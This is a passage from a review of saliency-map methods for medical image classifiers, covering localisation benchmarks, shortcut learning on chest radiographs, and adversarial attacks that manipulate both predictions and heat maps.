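| Localisation network | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average picture, which is made without looking at the patient's film. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it for pneumothorax and did worse for pneumonia. Some of the overlap didn't require a trained classifier. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from networks with random weights matched the marked boxes better than those from trained networks.

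For the randomisation test, Arun and colleagues scrambled InceptionV3 layer by layer and used SSIM to compare the final map with the original. A method passed if the two maps were less alike than maps of two different radiographs typically are. They tested repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and reproducibility by comparing maps from InceptionV3 with maps from DenseNet-121. To pass either of these tests, a method needed an SSIM of at least 0.5. The table lists the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

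| Method | Beats average marking | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | no, no | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| SmoothGrad | no, no | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Integrated Gradients | no, no | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | no, no | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Grad-CAM | no, no | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, pass |
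| Guided backpropagation | no, no | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no, no | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| XRAI | yes, yes | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass |

XRAI localised disease best but failed the randomisation test on both collections. This may be because its regions follow the visible structures in the image, which do not change when the weights do. That would also help explain why its repeatability was the highest of the eight methods (0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia). A map that ignored the network completely would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability counts in a method's favour only if the method also passes the randomisation test.

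Low repeatability is harder to interpret. SmoothGrad maps from the two copies of InceptionV3 had an SSIM of only 0.176 for pneumothorax, while two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976. The two classifiers may have learned to use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not agree across models. Either way, after a hospital updates its software, the highlighted area for the same patient may move even if the new version is just as accurate, and doctors may start to doubt the model.

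Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed here after failing in the original experiments, and three of the other methods failed on one collection and passed on the other. No method has a consistent result that a vendor could cite from the literature.

### Seven methods against radiologists

A localisation score also needs a human benchmark, because radiologists don't outline disease identically. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) provides one. This is the seven-method comparison whose researchers called the maps unready for validating individual decisions. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the Stanford test set of 668 radiographs, and their outlines served as the ground truth. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Saporta and colleagues published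 the outlines and points as CheXlocalize.

Saporta and colleagues tried three convolutional networks, each as an ensemble of 30 trained versions whose maps they averaged. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally localised best, but averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. For atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the maps overlapped the true outlines better than the radiologists' outlines did, but they did not beat the radiologists' hit rate for any finding. The radiologists' best average overlap was 0.720, for enlarged hearts, so a score well short of 1 can still be as good as an expert's.

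A doctor who judged the network by its saliency maps for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, might think it much less accurate than it is. The network almost always scored radiographs with a device higher than those without one (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point of the map lay on a device in only 35.5% of the images that contained one.

Size and shape help explain such gaps. Saporta and colleagues scaled each feature so that 0 was the smallest value for a finding and 1 the largest. Between those extremes, overlap rose by 0.566 with the size of the marked area and fell by 0.425 with its elongation, the ratio of its long side to its short side. Overlap also fell when the area filled less of its enclosing rectangle. They tested each feature on its own, so the figures don't separate the effect of thinness from that of small size. A heat map that misses a small nodule or a thin rim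 of air is weaker evidence against the model than one that misses a large effusion.

The maps also overlapped better with the disease when the model gave a higher probability, but the link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across 2,365 cases. Part of that correlation comes from the calculation itself, because Saporta and colleagues deleted the map's outline when the probability fell below a cut-off, which automatically gave diseased images with low probabilities an overlap of zero. The hit rate avoids this problem because every map has a hottest point. Using the hit rate, they found a positive link for only four of the ten findings, so a high probability doesn't reliably mean that the map is in the right place.

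### Do the results carry over to transformers?

Both chest radiograph studies used only convolutional networks. Vision transformers pose a practical problem for Grad-CAM. ViT-B/16 computes its score from a class token, an extra element that gathers information from the image patches. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the final grid of patches therefore receives no gradient, so Grad-CAM has to take its feature maps from just before the last block of the network.

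Averaging the gradients over the grid is also borrowed from the version of Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and feature values cell by cell. "Grad-CAM" on a transformer can therefore refer to different calculations, and papers don't always specify which. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, lists several conference papers that applied Grad-CAM to transformers but cited only the convolutional version.

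Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks, using 1,000 everyday photographs. They ranked the methods by how often the map's highest-scoring point fell inside a box around the object, then correlated the rankings for each pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring point fell inside the box in 98% of photographs with the convolutional ResNet-50 and in 93% with ViT-B/16. With EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, the figure was 55%, slightly lower than for a random point.

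The high scores are inflated because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of the heat fell within the object's exact outline. For Grad-CAM, the share was 58% on ResNet-50, 56% on ViT-B/16 and 27% on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 18% for a random map. No method they scored this way exceeded 60% on any network. Loose boxes around large lesions can inflate scores in the same way.

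Medical studies disagree about Grad-CAM on transformers. *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared four convolutional networks with a transformer on lung CT. According to the abstract, the maps are much less faithful for the transformer, but the transformer has the most precise localisation according to the analysis. The paper is weak evidence for either conclusion because it reports no scores for the measures of localisation, faithfulness and consistency it defines, and its discussion of the maps covers ten example slices.

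*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM gave more precise maps than a method based on attention weights on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. Grad-CAM worked best on DINO, a transformer that first trains without labels. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on ten medical datasets. Grad-CAM ranked first overall for ViT-Base but only fourth for ResNet-50. For CLIP, which has the same transformer design as ViT-Base but learned from images paired with text, a method that hides patches of the image ranked first. How a network is trained can therefore change the ranking even when its design stays the same.

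However, Kowsar and colleagues had no expert markings for these rankings. Their localisation scores measure how quickly the model's output recovers as the software restores the highlighted parts of a blurred image, which is closer to measuring faithfulness than localisation. They also excluded both chest radiograph collections and every image the model got wrong. Together, the newer studies rule out the general claim that Grad-CAM fails on transformers. They also show that a good result on DenseNet-121 can't be relied on for a product built on a transformer.

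### Maps for wrong predictions

A study that scores saliency maps only on diseased or correctly classified images can't show whether the maps give false reassurance. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) included misclassified images in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* They generated 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which several radiologists drew boxes around the findings. The maps overlapped modestly with the boxes, even when the predictions were correct.

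Their most important result is that when the network predicted the wrong finding on a radiograph, the heat still concentrated on real abnormalities, 9.8% above the level they calculated for chance. This false reassurance is especially convincing because a doctor who checks the highlighted area does find something wrong there, and may accept the network's incorrect label. The result doesn't cover false alarms on healthy lungs, where there is no abnormality to highlight.

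Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the map highlighted the disease, and "blind" misses, where it didn't. For Swin-B, a transformer, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. The heart is easy for a map to highlight, so those cases are weak evidence, but the overall share suggests that a map can highlight the disease when the model wrongly answers "no" as well as when it wrongly answers "yes". They made maps only for the finding with the highest score, which excluded atelectasis, consolidation and pneumothorax, so the question remains open for those three.

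They also ran the randomisation test, using the same saliency method on three networks, and got different results. The correlation between the maps before and after scrambling was 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which they counted as a marginal failure, 0.263 for the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the network too, so a vendor should run the test on the network it sells.

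### Is the map or the model at fault?

Saporta and colleagues raise an objection to their own comparison. A map that misses the disease gets a low localisation score, but there are three possible explanations. The model may be relying on the wrong evidence and the map may show this correctly, the model may be using the right evidence while the map misrepresents it, or both may be at fault. They call the second possibility the nightmare scenario, since a hospital would reject a working model because of a bad map.

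When a saliency map highlights the edges of a scan, the model may be relying on the edges, or the map may be misrepresenting what the model uses. Panboonyuen found that the maps for DenseNet-161, a convolutional network, highlighted the edges of the CT slices, and took this as a sign of shortcut learning. That may be correct, but the network was 88% accurate, one percentage point below the transformer, and a misleading map would look the same. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to test how much worse the network performs when the edges are hidden.

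Comparisons that change the network and the saliency method at the same time can't show how much each contributed to an improvement. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted its core. The paper presents the transformer as easier to explain, but the transformer's maps came from attention weights, not Grad-CAM.

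Keeping the network fixed and changing only the saliency method is more informative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) does this for a small transformer that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. The test deletes pixels from hottest to coldest and averages the model's score along the way, so a low result means the map highlighted pixels that the score depends on. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as deleting pixels at random (0.480). Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, scored 0.221 on the same network, so the difference must come from the maps.

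The fault may even lie in how Grad-CAM was set up. The maps came from the transformer's last layer, and if the software read that layer's output, the patches there may have had no gradient.

Another objection is that these classifiers were trained to predict the correct label, not to outline disease. A network may therefore use one corner of a collapsed lung and ignore the rest, or rely on the windpipe, which a collapse can pull to one side. A faithful map would then overlap poorly with the radiologist's outline. Arun and colleagues mention other helpful features outside the marked areas, such as a chest tube in a patient with pneumothorax or the low lung volumes of someone too ill to stand for the X-ray. The overlap score counts all of these as errors, although some are legitimate signs and others are shortcuts that could fail at another hospital.

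A network can classify tumours in brain scans accurately even when its saliency map rarely peaks on them. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), two networks classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, yet Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the tumour less than 13% of the time. The paper doesn't conclude whether the networks relied on anything outside the tumour, and these figures aren't enough to tell.

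The objection makes localisation scores weaker evidence about a model's reasoning, but they are still evidence about whether a map helps a doctor find disease. A doctor who follows a map to the wrong place loses time whether the fault lies in the map or the model. Arun and colleagues accept that saliency maps were never meant to replace outlines of disease, but they test them in that role because clinical researchers use them that way. To locate disease, they recommend a network trained for that task. If that network runs alongside the classifier, however, its outline shows where it finds disease, not why the classifier flagged the image.

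To tell whether the map or the model is at fault, researchers need to know independently what the network uses. The experiments with several objects in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* were designed to provide this knowledge, because only one object determined the label. On real radiographs, researchers can come close by adding a marker that predicts the label, confirming that the network depends on it, and checking whether the map highlights it.

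## Looking for shortcuts: what the maps reveal and what they miss

The best-known successes of saliency maps in medical imaging are cases where the map highlighted something other than disease. In those cases, the map only gave researchers a reason to suspect a problem with the model, and they needed other experiments to test that suspicion.

### Hospital markers, COVID-19 and a chest tube

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a DenseNet-121 network on radiographs from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. On new images from the two hospitals combined, the network's AUC for pneumonia was 0.931. The AUC was lower on images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805), the NIH alone (0.733), and a third source in Indiana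 (0.815).

The combined figure can exceed the other two because the AUC compares every diseased case with every healthy one, including pairs from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. A network that recognises only the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

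Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. These well-known maps therefore explain the hospital network, not the pneumonia network. Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. In *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) credit Zech and colleagues with showing that the pneumonia network itself sometimes relied on these tokens.

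Highlighting the token also made the problem look smaller than it was. In an average NIH image, 35.7 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left most of the clues in place. Zech and colleagues had to subtract the map's average value to make the token stand out.

The strongest evidence that the pneumonia network used which hospital an image came from is an experiment without heat maps. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but was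 0.641 in Indiana. The gap clearly grew, but it is less certain that the network got worse in Indiana, because only 39 patients there had pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana AUCs overlap.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. The explanations highlighted left/right markers and the brightness of the image borders. The networks then failed at new hospitals. This confirmed that they had learned something that didn't transfer, but it didn't show that they had learned the markers. DeGrave and colleagues also used generative networks, which can redraw a radiograph without COVID-19 to resemble one with it. If such a network alters a marker, that marker differs between the two groups of images, so a classifier could have learned it too.

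The example in *MedicalPatchNet* is a single radiograph that the model wrongly flagged for pneumothorax. MedicalPatchNet cuts the image into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the raw scores:

*z* = (1/64) Σ *z*ᵢ

The map displays the *z*ᵢ, so it is an exact breakdown of the score, and every square that affects the result appears in it. This restriction barely reduced accuracy, with an average AUC over ten findings of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network of the same type. In the wrongly flagged image, the map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air from a pneumothorax. Wienholt and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM and two related methods to the conventional network, and these highlighted the tube as well.

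They concluded that the model had used a shortcut. The arithmetic shows that the squares containing the tube raised MedicalPatchNet's score, but those squares also contain lung and ribs. A direct test would be to erase the tube from the image and check whether the flag disappears.

Evidence from whole datasets supports the suspicion. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on both the Stanford and the NIH radiographs dropped when the researchers excluded images with chest tubes. The drop could come from a shortcut, but it could also occur because patients with tubes tend to have larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) controls the link between tubes and pneumothorax more directly by building training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a tube.

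### Moving the heat to the right place

If saliency outside the diseased area reliably predicted that a model would fail on other data, training the model to keep saliency inside that area should improve its results on such data. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on two medical tasks with shortcuts they had built into the data.

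The first task was to detect enlarged hearts on radiographs from the NIH and PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the training data, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest, but in the test data 90% came from the NIH, so a network that had learned to recognise the source would do badly. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff often X-ray very ill patients from the front with a portable machine, while patients who can stand usually have the beam enter from behind. Viviano and colleagues took 90% of the training cases of pneumonia from one view and reversed the pattern in the test data.

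They trained small convolutional networks (ResNet-18) to ignore everything outside a mask. For pneumonia, the mask was the set of boxes marking the disease. For enlarged hearts, it was only a circle that cut off the edges of the image, so a high overlap there means the heat avoided the edges, not that it matched the heart. One training method shuffled the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalised the network if its internal features changed when those pixels were shuffled, and GradMask penalised large gradients outside the mask. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the intersection over union of the mask and an Integrated Gradients map.

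| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Outside pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, without the shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

An AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing because the network had learned to recognise the view, and in the test data the view predicted the wrong label. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, the best result with the shortcut present, while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask gave better maps, but its network did no better than chance. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps a great deal and the AUC only slightly. Shuffling the outside pixels gave the highest AUC, although the average map from those networks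 highlighted the shoulders even more than the ordinary network's did. A buyer who judged by the maps would have doubted the networks that performed best on the new data.

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure, but they cautioned that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data large. The pneumonia overlaps are also so low that small differences mean little. The shortcut did affect the maps. In both tasks, the overlap was lower for ordinary networks trained with the shortcut than for those trained without it (0.33 compared with 0.42, and 0.05 compared with 0.10). However, someone assessing a product has no version of the network trained on unbiased data for comparison.

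In a simpler experiment with drawings of crosses, the shortcut was a small box in one corner, and models with better maps also generalised better. This link may have disappeared on radiographs because the shortcuts there, a hospital's imaging style or the direction of the beam, affect the whole image.

### Planted shortcuts and users who don't know about them

In most cases where saliency maps exposed a shortcut, the researchers already knew what a suspicious map would look like. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know. They used photographs of dogs, knee radiographs, and hand radiographs from which a network estimates a child's stage of bone development. As one shortcut, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every hand radiograph in the pre-puberty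 class. Their other shortcuts were vertical stripes and a slight blur of the background.

They first made sure that the networks depended on the planted feature. They added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class linked with the feature. They called a network dependent if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the features. Most clinical examples lack this check, which establishes what the network uses before anyone looks at a map.

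They then compared the saliency maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the SSIM between the two maps, first for hands and then for knees.

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the tag | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.61, 0.63 |

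The maps of networks that depend on the tag highlight it, so a user who already suspects the tag can find support for the suspicion by looking at tagged images. But the maps of networks that ignore the tag highlight it almost as much. For SmoothGrad on knees, the scores are 0.49 for the dependent networks and 0.48 for those that ignore the tag. A highlighted hospital marker can therefore lead a user to doubt a sound model. Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed in the original weight-randomisation test, has the highest scores in both rows, as one would expect of a method that outlines prominent objects whether or not the network uses them.

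A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the dependent and normal networks' maps for such images, reasoning that similar maps would give the user no warning. The SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation on hands but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, a weak resemblance by their own rule of thumb. They still concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The conclusion is plausible because a user might not recognize the difference as a warning. Maps can differ for reasons unrelated to any shortcut, as they did when Arun and colleagues compared separately trained copies of one network.

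With the background blur, the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a network that depended on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts, compared with 4 for a normal network. The maps made people hesitate to recommend the faulty network but didn't lead them to reject it. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and was using TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a visible tag. The participants weren't doctors and the images weren't medical, so the study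 provides little evidence about how a radiologist would react to a map that highlights a familiar object such as a chest tube.

One textbook exercise gives a more hopeful result for Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to associate a white square in the corner of a photograph with cars. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on that corner in all the images with the square and in 92% of those without it. The gradient map's hottest point fell there in 96% and 56% of them, respectively. A viewer who didn't know about the square might therefore have noticed the heat on an empty corner. That depends on the shortcut always being in the same place, and the viewer would still have to decide that the heat meant something.

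### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had scored the maps. In a simulation, they applied the same SSIM measures to perfect heat maps and to random noise. The score for highlighting a known shortcut was 1.000 for the perfect maps and 0.965 for the noise, a difference too small for the measure to establish how informative a real map is.

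Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from a heat map whether the network behind it depends on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 normal ones, using computer-generated images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the Integrated Gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the maps contained no usable information.

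The accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection of shapes and at least 0.987 on the other. On the second collection, it was at least 0.984 for images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class linked with it. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person. So a saliency map can contain evidence of a shortcut even when it looks normal.

This finding contradicts the strongest reading of Adebayo's result, that the maps hold no information about unknown shortcuts, but it is of little use to a doctor or a buyer. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. To repeat this for a chest radiograph product, someone would have to guess the shortcut and train dozens of networks with and without it. Once they had guessed the shortcut, it would be easier to test the product for it directly. The images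 were also far simpler than radiographs.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) objects that researchers usually inspect saliency maps one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Its method, OSCAR, compares maps across a whole dataset to identify regions that may contain a shortcut. Because OSCAR works region by region, it is best suited to shortcuts confined to part of the image.

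### Shortcuts without a location

Many shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows among their sources, and several of these can alter every part of an image. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable radiograph came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. They later found that the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and that its images were stored with inverted colours, so air appeared white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

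A heat map can hide such a shortcut. Suppose a network like DenseNet-121 computes its score by averaging the 100 cells in its class activation map, with a bias of 0. The contrast of a certain scanner adds 0.5 to every cell, and a shadow in the lung adds another 3 to five cells. The cells add up to 50 + 15 = 65, so the raw score is 0.65 and the probability is 0.66. The map is brightest over the shadow, but more than three quarters of the score comes from the scanner. Without the scanner's contribution, the raw score would be 0.15 and the probability 0.54, which could change whether the image is flagged.

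On the screen, the five lung cells have a value of 3.5 and all the others have 0.5, which is 14% of the maximum. Viewing software that hides everything below 15% of the maximum shows only a neat spot on the lung. It hides the shortcut, even though the map's values are correct and include it.

MedicalPatchNet has the same limitation, even though its map is an exact breakdown of the score. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer's image processing or a typical overall contrast would affect all the squares alike, so the map would look fairly uniform and could not isolate the cause.

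Whether a saliency map reveals a shortcut may also depend on where in the network the shortcut arises. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes research in which noise spread over the whole image showed up in a network's early layers, while a red square showed up in the later ones. Grad-CAM usually uses the last layers, so it may be more likely to reveal the square than the noise.

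### Shortcuts that overlap the organ

A shortcut can also lie where a doctor expects the map to highlight disease. A chest tube, for example, crosses the area around the lung where a pneumothorax forms. On a coarse Grad-CAM grid, the tube and the trapped air can fall in the same cell, so a radiologist would probably accept the map as showing the disease. MedicalPatchNet's finer map made the tube recognisable because the highlighted area followed its course.

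A model can use location itself as a shortcut. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps of a DenseNet concentrated on the upper right lung. The paper links this to where pneumothoraces caused by medical procedures tend to occur in the Stanford collection. The same pattern failed on MIMIC-CXR, which has a different patient population. An expert would have had no reason to object to the maps, because they highlighted the correct organ. But the paper's explanation is partly inferred from heat maps, so it needs a separate test, such as comparing how well the network detects a pneumothorax on the right and on the left.

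The same paper reports a failure that the position of the heat could not have revealed. Calibration error measures how far a network's stated probabilities differ from the actual frequency of a finding. For fluid around the lung, another network's calibration error rose from 0.100 to 0.181 on the new collection. A heat map does not show how often patients with a given score have the disease, so the heat can stay on the lungs while the probabilities become less trustworthy.

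A saliency map can't highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when its absence causes the error. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that has learned to detect pneumothorax from chest tubes might miss the condition in the emergency department, where patients haven't had a tube inserted yet.

### What a suspicious map and a clean map are worth

A suspicious map is useful because it gives researchers something to test. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a potential shortcut in endoscopy. For one image of a normal caecum (the beginning of the large intestine), the map for a ResNet50 network highlighted a green inset in the corner, which the ScopeGuide system adds to show the position of the endoscope. Covering the inset and running the network again would show whether the prediction depends on it, and repeating this on many images would show how often. The hottest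 point in the same network's maps fell inside the polyp in 86.8% of 500 polyp images, so a network can have good maps for one class and a doubtful one for another.

If removing the suspicious feature doesn't change the prediction, the map wrongly suggested a shortcut, as the maps of Adebayo's normal networks would have. If the prediction changes, the feature matters, though a crude edit can also change the prediction just by making the image look unnatural. Testing at another hospital is a good further check, but it won't expose every shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so a network that detects tubes may do well at every hospital and still miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

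A clean map offers no such lead. The network may have no shortcut, or it may have one that is spread over the image, lies on the organ or doesn't occur in the images shown. The map may also be unfaithful. Some papers still treat clean maps as proof. *Few-Shot Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Tuberculosis Detection Using DenseNet* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for one healthy and one diseased patient and concludes from them that "the model is learning correctly". *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) uses seven explanation methods and infers that its predictions rest on anatomy rather than on confounders in the data. Using seven methods helps if one is unfaithful, but all seven produce maps, so they could all miss a shortcut that is spread over the image, such as a difference in contrast between scanners. The paper also applied them only to images that contained the finding, which excludes false alarms such as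 the one that exposed the chest tube.

*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) is more careful with similar evidence. It treats its maps as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of what caused the prediction. In a patient with an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, the map highlighted the heart and not the device, but that doesn't rule out the pacemaker as a shortcut. A buyer can test whether pacemakers matter without a heat map, by comparing the model's false alarms in patients with and without pacemakers.

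## Testing the map on adversarial images

Another way to test a saliency map is to check whether it changes with the model's prediction on adversarial images. The map should change when the prediction changes (responsiveness) and stay the same when the prediction stays the same and the image barely changes (stability). Researchers have made common saliency methods fail both tests on chest radiographs.

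### Attacks on the prediction alone

Most adversarial attacks target only the prediction. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that detects tumour cells in microscope images of breast tissue. The network looked sound by the usual standards, with an AUC of 0.96 and gradient maps that highlighted tumour cells. But alterations tailored to each image reversed its answer every time, even when no pixel changed by more than the smallest step the image format can store. They also computed a single pattern that worked on new images. Adding it made the network miss the tumour in 319 of 376 images (84.8%) that it had classified correctly.

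A pathologist recognised the tumours about as often in the altered images as in the originals. The pathologist labelled two sets of 20 tumour images in both forms, recognising 17 originals and 18 altered images in one set, and 18 of each in the other.

When an attack made the network miss a tumour, the heat in the saliency map moved away from the tumour cells, and when it caused a false alarm, the heat moved towards normal cells. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reports something similar with Grad-CAM. In its medical examples, the heat moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, whereas in a photograph of a cat it only moved from the ear to the face.

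These results suggest that if the map highlights a strange place, someone may have tampered with the image. But both groups showed only a few example maps and did not measure how often the highlighted area moved. The area can also move just because the software explains the highest-scoring class and the attack has changed which class that is.

The alarm would also go off far too often. Even without an attacker, the hottest point missed the disease in 31% of the images that DenseNet-121 correctly flagged at Stanford. If someone had tampered with one flagged image in 1,000, and the hottest point always missed the disease on that image, there would still be about 310 false alarms for every real one.

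A map that changes a lot under attack is not necessarily a better explanation either. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) compares maps of medical images before and after an ordinary attack. The correlation between the two maps was close to 0 for its proposed method on retinal scans and chest radiographs, lower than for the other methods. The paper cautions that the low correlation shows sensitivity to that particular alteration but does not by itself establish faithfulness.

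Ma and colleagues found that the network's internal features were a better way to detect attacks, distinguishing altered images from untouched ones with an AUC above 0.98. However, they expected that attackers could learn to produce features that look normal. Attackers can also produce saliency maps that look normal.

### Adding the map to the aim

An attacker who wants to control both the prediction and the map can search for an altered image *x*′ that looks almost identical to the original *x* and makes this sum as small as possible:

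*A*(*p*(*x*′), *p*ₜ) + *λB*(*M*(*x*′), *M*ₜ)

Here *p*(*x*′) and *M*(*x*′) are the prediction and the map for the altered image, and *p*ₜ and *M*ₜ are the ones the attacker wants. *A* and *B* measure how far the prediction and the map are from those targets, and *λ* sets the weight given to the map.

An ordinary attack sets *λ* to 0, so the map is unconstrained. To defeat the alarm, the attacker searches for alterations that cause a wrong prediction but preserve the original map. The attacker can also search for alterations that preserve the original prediction but produce a map of their choosing.

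Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022) tested both combinations in an early version of their study, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps*. They call responsiveness "sensitivity" and stability "robustness". The 2024 version adds a commercial product and human readers.

Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, on radiographs from CheXpert to detect atelectasis, enlarged hearts, consolidation, oedema and fluid around the lung. Of the 191,229 radiographs they report, only 202 were used for testing, and the rest were for training and validation. Both networks had an average AUC of 0.88. The seven saliency methods were the gradient map, the gradient map multiplied by the image, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI.

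### Wrong predictions with nearly unchanged maps

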